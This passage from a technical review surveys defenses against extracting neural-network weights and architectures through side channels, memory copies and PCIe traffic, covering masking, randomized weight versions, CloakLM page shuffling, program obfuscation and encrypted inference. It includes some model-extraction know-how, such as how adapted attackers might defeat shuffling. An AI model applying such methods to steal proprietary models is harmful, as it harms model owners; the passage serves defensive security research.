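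Random noise is also a limited defense, since Hu and colleagues' recognizer still identified most layers when they added noise to its measurements. An observer can average out the noise over many recordings of the same network, unless the disguise also changes the amount of work. Padding to a fixed maximum is safer because every network then produces the same pattern, but it adds more overhead.

### Masking and shuffled weights

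Some defenses, such as masking, protect the weights but not the architecture. A chip that uses masking splits each secret number into random parts and computes on the parts separately, so its power use and emissions no longer match the number. Masking doesn't change the sizes of the layers or the order in which they run.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) explains why such defenses are hard to add to existing chips. Masking needs different circuits for basic arithmetic. Shuffling the order of calculations assumes that a chip does them one at a time, whereas GPUs and Google's TPUs do many at once. Kurian and colleagues instead trained several versions of each layer's weights that work in any combination, and picked one version of each layer at random for every input. With three versions of each of 28 layers, there are 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations.

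The Edge TPU can't choose between versions with an ordinary "if" instruction, so for convolutional layers the method computes every version, multiplies the chosen result by 1 and the others by 0, and adds them up. Model size and running time therefore grow in proportion to the number of versions. When the versions differed enough, the leakage fell below the usual detection threshold for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

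Kurian and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the layer settings, which they had recovered from the same kind of chip in *TPUXtract*. The new defense makes it harder to recover the weights, but it doesn't stop the attacker from recovering the layer settings.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a defense for language models on ordinary GPUs. Serving software normally stores each layer's weights in one continuous region of memory, in layer order. An attacker who copies the memory or records the transfers can use this pattern to reconstruct the model. *CloakLM* loads the layers in random order and scatters their weights across separate two-megabyte pages of memory. It also sends dummy traffic over the PCIe connection between the main processor and the GPU, which leaves less capacity for an attacker to copy data through it.

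The tests covered models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the defense cut the share of address ranges stored in continuous physical memory from 91.41% to 2.38%. In about eight hours, the researchers could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of an undefended model from a copy of the GPU's memory, but not even 64 megabytes of a defended one. They also emulated an attack that records PCIe traffic. It copied an undefended small image classifier exactly, but shuffling the layers cut the copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing between two classes.

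*CloakLM* caused no measurable slowdown while a model was answering. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, and shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Reshuffling every 1,500 steps hardly affected performance, but reshuffling much more often slowed the model down.

These results don't show that *CloakLM* can hide an architecture. Jain, Go and Mahajan assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, because earlier studies had shown that outsiders can often infer it. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Shuffling layers doesn't necessarily hide how they fit together. An observer who saw the digit network's two matrices in the wrong order, but could tell that they had 100,352 and 1,280 weights, could use the known input and output sizes to put them back in order.

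The tests also didn't include an attacker who had adapted to the defense. In the memory test, the attacker rearranged pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Someone who first grouped pages by statistical similarity might need fewer attempts. *CloakLM* also assumes that the computer's operating system and drivers are trustworthy. It therefore suits a model owner who rents a machine and worries about other tenants or someone tapping the wiring, but not one whose customer controls the whole machine.

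### Program obfuscation

Under homomorphic encryption, the evaluator can't read the answer without the owner's key. With program obfuscation, the owner would instead give the evaluator a scrambled program. The evaluator could run it on its own unencrypted data and read the results, without further help from the owner. Ideally, it would learn nothing about the program beyond those results.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this ideal for every program. They constructed programs that output a secret when given a working copy of their own code as input. Anyone who holds an obfuscated version can run it on itself and learn the secret, while someone who can only send inputs to the program has no copy to use.

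Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same answer to every input, then

O(C₀) ≈ O(C₁),

which means that no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such a scheme from well-studied assumptions.

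This guarantee would help hide an architecture. The 8-layer network in the padding example and its 16-layer version always give the same answers. If the owner made both circuits the same size before obfuscating one of them, the evaluator couldn't tell which it had received. It could still query the network without limit, though, and train an imitation on the answers. If the answers included all the logits, it could also calculate the hidden dimension.

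The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Liu and colleagues note that Garg and colleagues' scheme relies on universal circuits, and that the efficiency of one implementation depends closely on the size of those circuits. The digit network would therefore start with more than 100 billion gates before obfuscation added any overhead. Early implementations could handle only toy programs, and a language model is many orders of magnitude larger.

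### Keeping the network on the owner's machine

An owner can avoid most of this overhead by keeping the network and running it on data the user has encrypted, as in *Crypto-Nets* and *EI-DDLGN*. The owner still has to hide the traces that circuit privacy covers, but doesn't need to disguise every layer.

This works only if the owner really runs the machine, and Sperling and Kulkarni observe that companies increasingly outsource encrypted computation to third-party servers.

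The fastest ways of protecting the user's data don't always hide the network's architecture from the user. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) ran SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network, in 2.8 seconds on a GPU with 420 mebibytes of communication, but its protocol is interactive, so the user normally has to know the layers. Purely homomorphic systems keep the layers on the server but take longer.

A trusted execution environment in the owner's data center would be much faster, with a slowdown of a few percent. The user would encrypt the prompt so that only the protected region could read it. The owner operates the hardware and already knows the architecture, so side channels threaten the user's prompts rather than the architecture. The user would have to trust the hardware and use attestation to check that the software didn't pass the prompts on.

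In all of these arrangements, users can't inspect or adapt the model, or keep using a version that the owner withdraws. They may also be unable to tell whether the owner has replaced it with a cheaper one. *EI-DDLGN* assumes that the server computes correctly, and most zero-knowledge proofs that could confirm this would reveal the architecture to the user. Users also have to send their data to an outside server, even if only in encrypted form, and some may not be allowed to do that. None of these arrangements work for users who need to run the model without an outside connection.
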